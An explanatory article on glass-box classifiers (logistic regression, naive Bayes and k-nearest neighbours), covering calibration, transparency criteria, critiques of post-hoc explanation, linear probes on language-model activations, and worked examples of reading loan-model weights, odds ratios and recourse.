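# Glass-box classifiers: reading logistic regression, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours, and where the reading fails

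## The three classifiers and how each one decides

A classifier assigns each new case to one of a fixed set of classes, as when a mail filter sorts messages into spam and not spam. A glass-box classifier is one whose own parts (its weights, probabilities or stored cases) a person can inspect and use to follow its decisions, without a second model to explain the first. A person can't do this with a black-box classifier, either because it is too complicated to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Logistic regression, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours are long-established classifiers that usually count as glass boxes, though whether a particular one does also depends on its size and inputs.

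### Cases, probabilities and thresholds

These classifiers work from a table in which each row is a case and each column is a feature, an input such as age or number of missed payments. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) use a made-up table of lung patients in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. The first patient has a lung capacity of 3.2 litres, 5.1 parts per million of carbon monoxide in the breath and a positive Covid-19 test; the second has 4.5 litres, 2.8 parts per million and a negative test. The test result to be predicted is called the label, and a collection of rows with known labels is a training set. Guidotti and colleagues suppose that some unknown process connects features to labels, and they define a model as an approximation of that process. Under this definition, the model has to resemble the process only in its outputs.

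With two classes, the class of interest (the positive class) is usually labelled 1 and the other 0. Most classifiers first produce a probability p that the case belongs to class 1. This probability can also be expressed as odds, p/(1−p), or as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. The example in UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* starts with the complementary probability, 0.8, which gives odds of 4 and log-odds of +1.39. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0.

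Log-odds are useful because they can take any value, so one can keep adding to them, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. However, equal changes in log-odds do not produce equal changes in probability. Adding 1 to log-odds of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but adding 1 to log-odds of 3 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98.

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the probability above which a case counts as positive. The default of 0.5 is right only when both kinds of error cost the same. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to divide the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of one false positive and one false negative. If a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, the threshold is 4/(4+1) = 0.8. At that probability, the expected cost of saying yes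 (a 0.2 chance of losing 4) equals the expected cost of saying no (a 0.8 chance of losing 1). On the log-odds scale, this moves the threshold from 0 to 1.39 without changing the model. So anyone who wants to know why a bank refused an application needs the threshold as well as the model.

The rule also assumes that the predicted probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies: among all cases with a predicted probability of s, a share s should turn out positive. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten cases that each get 0.7. If the prediction proves right for seven of them, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on those ten. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 of 123 rain forecasts, in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between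 40 and 49 per cent. That is 53 per cent, so those forecasts were slightly too low. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. A forecast can also be well calibrated without being informative. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30 per cent of days, and announces 0.3 every morning, is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

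log-odds = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the feature values of one case and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which many texts call coefficients. The constant w₀, the intercept, is the log-odds for a case whose features are all zero. A feature's contribution in a given case is its weight times its value. The curve only converts the sum from log-odds to a probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies a case as positive whenever the sum is above zero.

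Training finds the weights that make the known labels as probable as possible. No formula gives these weights directly, so the computer improves them step by step. *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, a draft textbook chapter (Mitchell, 2017), describes a procedure that starts with all weights at zero. To update a weight, the computer multiplies each training case's prediction error (the label minus the predicted probability) by the feature's value, adds up the results over all cases and moves the weight a small step in the direction of the total. It repeats this until the weights settle. The procedure ends at the best fit because there is no lower local maximum where it could stop. Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights to keep the model from fitting noise. The penalty pulls weights towards zero, and practitioners choose its strength, so the size of a weight partly reflects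 that choice.

What remains after training is one number per feature plus the intercept. The model no longer needs the training data.

The reader needs to know which class the author called 1 before interpreting a plus or minus sign. Mitchell, for example, first writes the formula so that a positive sum favours class 0, then flips the signs to match common usage.

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes logistic regression's probabilities as reasonably well calibrated. Lane cites a finding that the method is inherently overconfident, even with plenty of data and few parameters. Both can be true if the bias is small, but the finding Lane cites is a reason to check the calibration.

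The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic curve in 1838 as a model of population growth. According to Cramer's *The origins and development of the logit model* (2003), the statistician Joseph Berkson proposed it for dose-response experiments in 1944, and David Cox was among the first to develop it into a general tool for yes-or-no outcomes, from around 1960.

### Naive Bayes

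Naive Bayes starts from how common the positive class is and then adjusts the odds once for each feature:

odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

LRᵢ = P(xᵢ | class 1) / P(xᵢ | class 0)

The prior odds are the odds of class 1 before considering the features, usually the ratio of positive to negative cases in the training set. Each LR is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the feature value is among positive cases than among negative ones. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the log prior odds and one log likelihood ratio per feature. Each log likelihood ratio is that feature's contribution.

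The formula is Bayes' rule plus one assumption. Bayes' rule alone requires the probability of every combination of feature values within each class. For n yes-or-no features, Mitchell counts 2(2ⁿ − 1) probabilities to estimate. With 30 features that is about 2.1 billion (his text says more than 3 billion, which looks like a slip), and most of the combinations would never occur in the data. The naive assumption is that features are independent within each class, meaning that once the class is known, knowing one feature doesn't help predict another. In Mitchell's example, thunder and rain tend to occur together, but once we know whether there was lightning, knowing whether it rained doesn't help further in predicting thunder. With 30 features, this assumption reduces the number of probabilities to estimate from 2.1 billion to 60.

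Training is then mostly counting. For each feature value, the model calculates the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that had it, and stores these as a table of probabilities together with the class frequencies. For a numerical feature, it commonly stores a mean and a standard deviation per class. With raw counts, a value that never occurs among 50 positive training cases gets an estimated probability of zero in that class, so the likelihood ratio is zero and no other feature can change the result. The usual remedy, smoothing, adds a few imaginary cases spread evenly over the possible values. With one imaginary case for each value of a yes-or-no feature, the estimate becomes 1/52, about 0.02.

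Features in real data are seldom independent within a class, so naive Bayes can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the prior probability is 0.2, so the prior odds are 0.25, and a symptom has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 1 and the probability 0.5. If the clinic's software records the same symptom in two columns, naive Bayes multiplies by 4 twice. The odds become 4 and the probability 0.8, though the second column adds no information about the patient. Features that only partly overlap have a milder version of the same effect. Silva Filho and colleagues, Lane, and *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* all rate naive Bayes as poorly calibrated. The predicted class can still be right, because it depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls.

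One repair is to fit a correction curve to the model's output probabilities, as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) does. The reported probability then no longer follows from the sum of contributions alone, so the reader also needs the curve.

Naive Bayes and logistic regression look alike when written as sums, and Mitchell proves that they have exactly the same form when numerical features follow a bell curve in each class, with the same standard deviation σ in both. Each feature's log likelihood ratio is then a constant plus a weight times the feature's value. The weight is (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ², the gap between the two class means divided by the variance. If the assumptions hold and the training set grows without limit, the two methods converge to the same classifier. Otherwise they differ, because naive Bayes estimates each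 feature's contribution from that feature alone, while logistic regression fits all the weights together. If the symptom appeared in two columns, logistic regression would give the pair roughly the same total weight as one column alone.

An early version of naive Bayes comes from library science, where *Automatic indexing* (Maron, 1961) tested it as a way for a computer to sort documents by subject.

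### k-nearest neighbours

k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) has no weights and no table of probabilities. Faced with a new case, it finds the k stored cases most similar to it and takes a majority vote of their labels:

p = (number of positive cases among the k nearest) / k

The vote corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 on this share. "Most similar" needs a measure of distance. The common one is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between cases a and b, which squares the difference on each feature, adds the squares and takes the root:

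d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Guidotti and colleagues classify a new patient from their synthetic Covid-19 data with k = 5. The patient has a lung capacity of 4.71 and a carbon monoxide level of 6.09. The five nearest stored patients have capacities between 4.57 and 4.83 and levels between 6.00 and 6.09. Four of the five did not have Covid-19, so the majority vote correctly classifies the new patient as negative. The share of positives is 0.2, which again gives log-odds of −1.39.

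K-nearest neighbours has no fitting step. The model is the training set plus a few choices that people make: the value of k, the distance measure, and the units of the features. Units matter because a feature in grams produces larger differences than the same feature in kilograms. Sharing the model therefore means sharing the training records, which matters when those records belong to patients.

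k-NN's probabilities are coarse. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* uses k = 10, which allows only 11 different values, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. A unanimous vote gives exactly 0 or 1, though ten neighbours are hardly enough evidence for certainty. k-NN also combines all the features into a single distance, so its prediction is not a sum over features and it has no contributions in the sense that the other two methods do.

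The statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges described the method in a 1951 report for the US Air Force.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The weights, likelihood ratios or neighbours explain why the model gave a patient a low risk, and anyone with the model can check that explanation by redoing the arithmetic. The arithmetic cannot settle why the patient is at low risk, which depends on the patient's body and treatment.

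People often treat a statement about a model as a statement about the world. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that models are trained only to find associations, yet researchers often use them in the hope of learning about the natural world. An association may come from a third factor that isn't in the data. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the predictions to decide who could wait, these patients would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

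Such readings can still be useful to a scientist. Lipton allows that a surprising association can suggest a hypothesis to test, though the explanation then comes from the experiment.

The gap matters just as much to the person being judged. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. One feature is the debt ratio, which Lipton notes a borrower can lower by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. "A lower debt ratio will raise your score" is a correct explanation of the model, but a borrower who acts on it this way raises their score without becoming any better able to repay.

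## How to tell whether a model is a glass box

You can't tell whether a model is a glass box from the type of classifier alone. A logistic regression with four features can be written on an index card, but nobody could follow one with 40,000 features by hand, even though it uses the same formula. Lipton breaks transparency into three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

### Lipton's three tests

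Simulatability is the strictest test. A model passes if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. A large model can also require little work for each prediction. A decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions, might have thousands of branches even though each case passes through only a dozen of them.

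A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own. For example, a weight can represent the strength of the association between a feature and the label. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, because its weights refer to features that have no clear meaning.

A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if people understand it well enough to know how it will behave on new data, for instance that it will settle on a single answer. Lipton contrasts this with deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums. Their training works very well in practice, but no one can guarantee beforehand that it will work on a new problem.

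| | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | With few features: one multiplication each, a sum and a conversion to a probability | If the features mean something: one weight per feature | Yes: training climbs to a single best fit |
| Naive Bayes | With few features: one look-up and one multiplication each | If the features mean something: each ratio compares two frequencies | Yes: training is mostly counting |
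| k-nearest neighbours | Only with a small training set: one distance per stored case | Partly: a person can read the stored cases, but the distance merges the features | Yes: there is no fitting step |

Logistic regression normally has a single best fit, but if two columns are copies of each other, any division of the weight between them fits equally well, unless a penalty on large weights determines the split.

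k-NN needs far more arithmetic than the other two. With 1,000 stored patients and two features, finding the five nearest means squaring 2,000 differences. Counting the votes then takes seconds, but someone who sees only the five neighbours has to trust that no other stored patient was closer. The distance is also hard to interpret, since it may add squared litres to squared parts per million.

### Is naive Bayes decomposable?

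*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods and assigns each method one primary kind of transparency. Its classifications differ from those in this table. Logistic regression counts as decomposable, while naive Bayes and k-NN count only as algorithmically transparent.

Billa and colleagues differ from Lipton partly because they define "algorithmic transparency" differently. They use it for an open mathematical process from input to output, whereas Lipton applies it to the training procedure. Their requirement is weak, because a neural network with published weights also meets it, even though its process is billions of multiplications long. Billa and colleagues add that naive Bayes and k-NN rest on clear mathematical principles, which is harder to say of a large network.

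Even so, the classification seems unfair to naive Bayes. Billa and colleagues call a model decomposable if people can analyse its components independently, and they grant in an appendix that the likelihoods in naive Bayes show how each feature contributes. In one respect, a likelihood ratio is easier to analyse independently than a logistic weight, because it doesn't depend on which other features are included. It is also odd to put naive Bayes and logistic regression in different categories when Mitchell has proved that they can have exactly the same form.

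Naive Bayes stays readable even when its independence assumption fails, so the assumption doesn't justify the lower grade. If a clinic records a symptom twice, the model counts it twice and its estimate for the patient is wrong, but a reader can still follow the arithmetic, and two identical ratios side by side are a good clue to the error. Billa and colleagues might not object to any of this, since they list only the primary kind of transparency for each method.

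The grade is fairer to k-NN. Billa and colleagues argue that the similarity measure shows the influence of each feature. It shows how much each feature adds to the distance from one stored case, but not how much it contributes to the vote. They have a better answer to the complaint that k-NN, like many post-hoc methods, explains only one case at a time. They point out that a post-hoc method approximates the model, whereas the neighbours fully determine the prediction.

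### Complicated models and secret models

Lipton's tests assume that the person judging the model has access to it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, drops that assumption and counts a model as a black box if it is complicated, proprietary or both.

Outsiders can see which variables a complicated but public model uses and can study its parts, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple model that is kept secret. Secrecy also gives the owner a reason to add complexity, because outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very short formula.

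Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to judge the risk that a person will reoffend. Experts designed it from surveys, and it takes more than 130 inputs. Judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

### The case against explaining black boxes afterwards

A common way to explain a black box is to build a second model that imitates it and is easier to read. Rudin thinks this is a mistake when the stakes are high. If the explanation matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so a useful explanation has to differ from it somewhere. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the person reading it doesn't know whether it is wrong in their case.

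Close agreement wouldn't solve the problem either, because two models can reach the same predictions from different features. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that used race to predict COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. A model that uses race can therefore approximate a score that doesn't. If the formula had been public, anyone could have checked which inputs it used.

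Seeing the formula would also help judges. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Complexity also leaves more room for mistakes. If each of the survey's 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of being filled in wrongly, about 73 per cent of surveys will contain at least one error. Adding an explanation gives everyone a second model to troubleshoot.

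Rudin also rejects the idea that a counterfactual is enough, such as a bank telling an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have got them the loan. There are usually several such changes. The useful one is the one the applicant would find easiest, and the bank doesn't know which it is.

I don't think the fidelity argument is as strong as Rudin makes it.

Imperfect agreement between an explanation and a model shows that they differ somewhere, but they may still match in the case at hand. Testing the agreement on similar cases would make this less uncertain. Lipton is more lenient than Rudin towards post-hoc explanations, because people's accounts of their own decisions are also post-hoc and we still learn from them. But Lipton warns that an explanation designed to satisfy its audience can be plausible but misleading, as when a college attributes its admissions decisions to "leadership" and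 the real reason is race. Someone refused bail therefore has good reason to want the formula itself.

### Are linear models easier to follow than neural networks?

When explanations are unreliable, the obvious alternative is a model that doesn't need one, but Lipton disputes the common assumption that any linear model qualifies. A linear model with enough features is no longer simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through. Linear models also often need heavily engineered features to match a neural network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable. Neural networks tend to take raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs are at least meaningful. Lipton cites his earlier work on clinical records, where linear models approached the neural networks' performance only when they were no longer decomposable. He finds the usual claim for linear models uncontroversial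 only when it concerns algorithmic transparency.

Rudin recommends sparse models with meaningful features. A sparse linear model gives most features a weight of zero, so only a few remain to be read. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

One way to get a sparse model is to charge for every feature. RiskSLIM, a method that Rudin helped develop, restricts the weights to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and looks for the ones that minimise

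average logistic loss + λ × (number of non-zero weights)

Ordinary logistic regression minimises the logistic loss. λ is the penalty for each feature, so a feature stays in only if it lowers the loss by at least λ. Rudin shows a RiskSLIM scorecard for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It has five lines, each worth plus or minus one point.

This scorecard is simulatable and decomposable, so Lipton's objection doesn't apply to it. But Lipton's general point still holds, because the scorecard is readable due to its size and inputs rather than its linearity. This reply to Lipton also depends on a sparse model being accurate enough, which Rudin believes is usually true for tables with meaningful columns. Rudin accepts that selecting a few pixels makes no sense for images.

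### A large filter, a secret scorecard and engineered features

A spam filter that uses logistic regression with 10,000 word weights isn't simulatable, because nobody can hold the whole model in mind. But each weight belongs to a word, and absent words have a value of zero, so a message with 150 different words uses only 150 of the weights. A person could check the filter's decision on that message in an afternoon, though they couldn't foresee how it will treat every other message. A naive Bayes filter with yes-or-no word features takes longer to check, because the absence of a word has its own likelihood ratio, so all 10,000 features count in every message.

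Suppose a court keeps a five-line scorecard secret. The same model is then a glass box to its owner and a black box to the defendant. Someone who knew the five yes-or-no questions and could see the scores for invented cases could work out the scorecard from only six cases, one with every answer set to no and five with a single answer switched to yes. But a defendant normally sees at most their own score.

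Engineered features are harder to judge, because some are perfectly readable. The credit models that Lipton describes sort the age of a borrower's accounts into ranges, and anyone can understand a range. Mixtures are worse. Suppose a bank's model has two inputs:

- A = 0.5 × missed payments − 0.3 × years at address, with a weight of 2
- B = 0.7 × missed payments + 0.2 × years at address, with a weight of −1

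Neither weight means much alone, and a reader needs the recipes to convert them into weights on the original columns. Missed payments get 2 × 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.3, and years at address get 2 × (−0.3) − 0.2 = −0.8. This works because the mixtures are weighted sums. If the bank had multiplied the two columns together, the effect of a missed payment would depend on the years at address, and no single weight could describe it.

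### Linear probes

A linear probe is often an ordinary logistic regression, but its inputs have no names. Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, each word or word fragment gets a list of 4,096 entries. To build a probe, researchers collect activations for two kinds of text, such as true and false statements, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The training is transparent and every weight is visible, but a weight of 0.4 on entry 1,873 explains little because nobody knows what that entry measures.

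Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used probes to predict which steps of a model's written reasoning one could remove without losing the correct answer. They tried to translate a linear probe's weights into words by passing them through the part of the language model that converts activations into words. The results were meaningless for every model, dataset and layer. One layer's top words included "Haarlem", "Hughes" and "Cartoon". A separate, non-linear probe was right at least 80 per cent of the time, so the activations did contain the information.

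The weights may not even be reproducible. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines probes on networks that solve puzzles. On Sudoku, probes for the same target agreed in direction at only about 0.71 across random seeds, where 1 is perfect agreement. On mazes, high accuracy didn't guarantee a reproducible direction. Sparsity helps less here than it did with the scorecard. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites the known result that a common sparsity penalty selects arbitrarily among correlated inputs, and activations are often correlated. A short list of selected neurons may therefore be one of many that would work equally well.

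Using a probe to learn about the language model itself raises a further problem. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the direction that best separates two classes of activations from the direction in which moving an activation makes the language model treat it as the opposite class. Logistic regression estimates the first, which may differ from the second.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how far apart they can be. They study probes that predict a number by linear regression, and split the activations into uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on each direction is

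w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight. Take a direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Its weight is 10, while a direction with a covariance of 2 and a variance of 4 gets only 0.5. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.49.

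Emneby and colleagues tested this with probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They took the activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. With the unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. With a suitable penalty it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained to change the output. Testing the probe on new data doesn't reliably reveal the problem. In a small artificial network, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one, but steering the network with it had almost no effect. These results cover one language model and no logistic probes, so it is plausible but untested that logistic probes fail in the same way.

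### Giving a probe named inputs

Researchers have also tried to replace the nameless inputs with meaningful ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They hope each feature corresponds to one concept, but *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the features have no labels, so someone has to infer their meanings afterwards.

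Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with probes on raw activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks. They simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the options, the practitioner picked them for 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some studies report better results for SAEs, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the findings need not conflict, because the studies use different features, classifiers and baselines.

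A lower score might be acceptable in exchange for readable inputs, but the labels on those inputs can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatically written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, had picked up the English phrase rather than the concept. Its score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French.

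Although a plain probe's inputs have no names, we can learn what it detects by looking at what it responds to, without reading its weights. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one SAE feature that separated AI-written from human text responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to discover that the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic probe over 2.8 million words and word fragments, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation. The remaining advantage of an SAE probe is that it can divide a decision among several features.

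Other work looks elsewhere for names for a probe's inputs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces them back to describable features, such as ones for city names or French text. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that some of a language model's own neurons form as sparse a set of features as an SAE's, which might make the SAE unnecessary. Someone would still have to establish what each neuron responds to, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that such meanings are hard to verify when nobody knows the true features. For now, a linear probe is not a glass box, even though it has the same formula as a credit scorecard.

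### Questions to ask about any model

To tell whether a model is a glass box, it helps to count the parts in the whole model and the parts used in a single decision. An applicant contesting a refusal may need only the count for that decision, but an auditor looking for unfair treatment across all applicants needs the count for the whole model.

One test of a glass box is whether its inputs mean something. To check a feature, a reader can ask what would have to be different about the person for its value to rise by one. "One more missed payment" is an answer. If the only answer is a procedure for computing the feature, the reader needs to see that procedure. If the answer comes from another model, the reader needs to know how that answer was tested.

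Whether a model is a glass box depends partly on who can see its parts. Someone checking a decision needs the weights, the threshold and the case's recorded inputs. With k-NN, they need the stored cases, which a hospital may have good reasons to keep private.

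## Reading a logistic regression from its weights

To read a logistic regression, start with the sign of each weight and turn the weight into an odds ratio. Then work out each feature's contribution in the case at hand, and convert the total into a probability. The invented model below predicts whether a borrower will default on a loan, with default as class 1:

log-odds = −1.0 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.04 × income in thousands of euros − 0.5 × home owner

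"Home owner" is 1 for people who own their home and 0 for everyone else. The applicant owns a home, has missed two payments and earns €30,000.

| | Weight | Odds ratio | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.0 | | | −1.0 |
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 2.23 | 2 | +1.6 |
| Income (€1,000) | −0.04 | 0.96 | 30 | −1.2 |
| Home owner | −0.5 | 0.61 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | | −1.1 |

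### Sign and odds ratio

A positive weight means that the predicted risk rises when the feature rises and the other features stay the same. Here, missed payments raise the predicted risk, while income and home ownership lower it. If class 1 were repayment, every sign would be reversed. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, uses 1,000 German loan applications to predict whether a loan will succeed, so a negative weight on the loan's duration means that a longer loan counts against the applicant.

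The sign of a weight is a fact about the model, but the training data may barely support it. In Molnar's logistic regression for predicting cervical cancer, hormonal contraceptives have a weight of −0.12 with a standard error of 0.30. The standard error is roughly how much the weight would vary from one training sample to another, so a different sample could easily have produced a positive weight. Even when the data support the sign well, we may learn little from it about real borrowers, because features are often correlated and an association needn't be a cause.

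The odds ratio is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the weight. One missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8 = 2.23, whatever they were before. Two missed payments multiply them by e^1.6 = 4.95. An extra €1,000 of income lowers the odds by only about 4%, but an extra €10,000 multiplies them by e^(−0.4) = 0.67, cutting them by a third. Since 0.8/0.04 = 20, it takes €20,000 of extra income to offset one missed payment.

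### Contribution and probability

The applicant's contributions and the intercept add up to log-odds of −1.1, which the logistic curve converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.1), or 25 per cent. A third missed payment would raise the log-odds to −0.3 and the probability to 43 per cent. For someone who starts at log-odds of −4, one more missed payment raises the probability only from 1.8 to 3.9 per cent, although it multiplies the odds by 2.23 in both cases.

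Still, one step can never change the probability by more than a quarter of the weight, which is 20 percentage points for a missed payment. The change comes close to that limit only when the probability is near 50 per cent.

How much an odds ratio changes a person's risk depends on the risk they start with. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who learn that a one-unit increase in some feature multiplies their odds of a bad outcome by 5. With that increase, Alice's risk goes from 10 to about 36 per cent and Bob's from 25 to 62.5 per cent. If the threshold is 50 per cent, only Bob becomes high-risk. Neither could tell this from the odds ratio without converting the odds to probabilities. The researchers also found that even skilled readers struggled with such models.

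An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of the two risks, but people often confuse them. With an odds ratio of 2.23, the applicant's risk rises from 25 to 43 per cent, which is only 1.7 times as high. For the person who starts at 1.8 per cent, the risk rises 2.18-fold, so reading the odds ratio as "2.23 times as likely" does little harm. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* treats the two ratios as interchangeable only when the outcome affects about 10 per cent of people or fewer. With common outcomes the gap can be large. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a study of subsidies for malaria tests in which the odds ratio was 2.7, but people with the subsidy were only 1.45 times as likely to get tested. Both figures fit if about half of people got tested without the subsidy and about three-quarters did with it.

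### The smallest change that flips a decision

Suppose a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good borrower, so that the threshold is 0.2, or log-odds of −1.386, and the bank refuses the applicant. To find the change in one feature that would reverse this, divide the distance to the threshold by the feature's weight:

change needed = (log-odds at the threshold − current log-odds) / weight

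The distance is −1.386 − (−1.1) = −0.286. Dividing it by the income weight, −0.04, gives about 7.2, so the applicant would need to earn about €7,200 more. Dividing it by the missed-payments weight, 0.8, gives −0.36. Payments come in whole numbers, so this means one fewer missed payment, which lowers the risk to 13 per cent. Home ownership can't help because the applicant already owns a home.

The answer depends heavily on the threshold. At 10 per cent, one fewer missed payment would no longer be enough, and the applicant would need nearly €27,500 more income.

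The applicant also can't undo a missed payment. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define "recourse" as a person's ability to change a decision through features they can alter. People can't change some features at will, such as age, and can change others in only one direction, since they can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Ustun and colleagues wrote a program that searches all permitted combinations of changes and either finds the easiest one that works or proves that none does. In one of their made-up examples, a refused applicant could reverse the decision by cutting their credit cards from five to three, or their debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

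It's less clear which of several changes is the smallest, because there is no natural way to compare a change in the number of credit cards with a change in dollars of debt. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a 25-year-old earning €25,000 who could get a different decision by earning €40,000 more and being ten years older, or by being 45 years older. The second option changes fewer features, but the first is a smaller change once both features are on a comparable scale. They warn that a lender can pick its measure after seeing the options, for example to avoid revealing that a change of gender would have helped.

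As with FICO's debt ratio, a change that flips the decision doesn't necessarily make the loan safer. Rousseeuw considers a young man whose predicted chance of success is 48 per cent. That chance would rise to 89 per cent if he said the loan was for a used car, chose a shorter term and had his mother fill in the application.

### Weights in different units

Income has the smallest weight in the loan model, but only because of its units. If the bank recorded income in euros, the weight would be −0.00004, a thousand times smaller. The applicant's income would still contribute −0.00004 × 30,000 = −1.2, and no prediction would change.

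This is true when someone converts a finished model. Retraining in new units can change the predictions if the training includes a penalty on large weights. With income in millions of euros, the same effect would need a weight of −40, and the penalty would shrink that weight much more.

The size of a weight depends on the feature's units, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a more important feature. Rousseeuw gives a formula for a car's horsepower in which length in metres has a weight of −13.13 and top speed in miles per hour has a weight of 2.466. If length were measured in centimetres, its weight would be −0.1313.

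The usual remedy is to standardise the features by measuring each one in standard deviations. Each weight then shows the effect of a typical difference between cases. Suppose the standard deviation among the bank's applicants is 0.5 for missed payments and €20,000 for income. The standardised weights are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and −0.04 × 20 = −0.8, so income now looks twice as important. These weights depend on the group of applicants as well as on the model. At a branch where the standard deviation of income is €5,000, income's standardised weight would be −0.2.

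Standardising doesn't work for a feature with several unordered categories, such as the purpose of a loan. Rousseeuw therefore computes the feature's contribution for every case and takes the standard deviation of those contributions. In the German data, the purpose of the loan had a larger effect than its duration, interest rate or amount. In a model of who survived the Titanic, sex had the largest effect, followed by cabin class and age.

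### Reference categories

Logistic regression represents a categorical feature as yes-or-no columns, one fewer than the number of categories. The category without a column is the reference, and each weight compares another category with it. *Interpretation of the logistic regression coefficients* points out that going from the reference to another category changes that category's column from 0 to 1, so e to the power of the weight is again an odds ratio.

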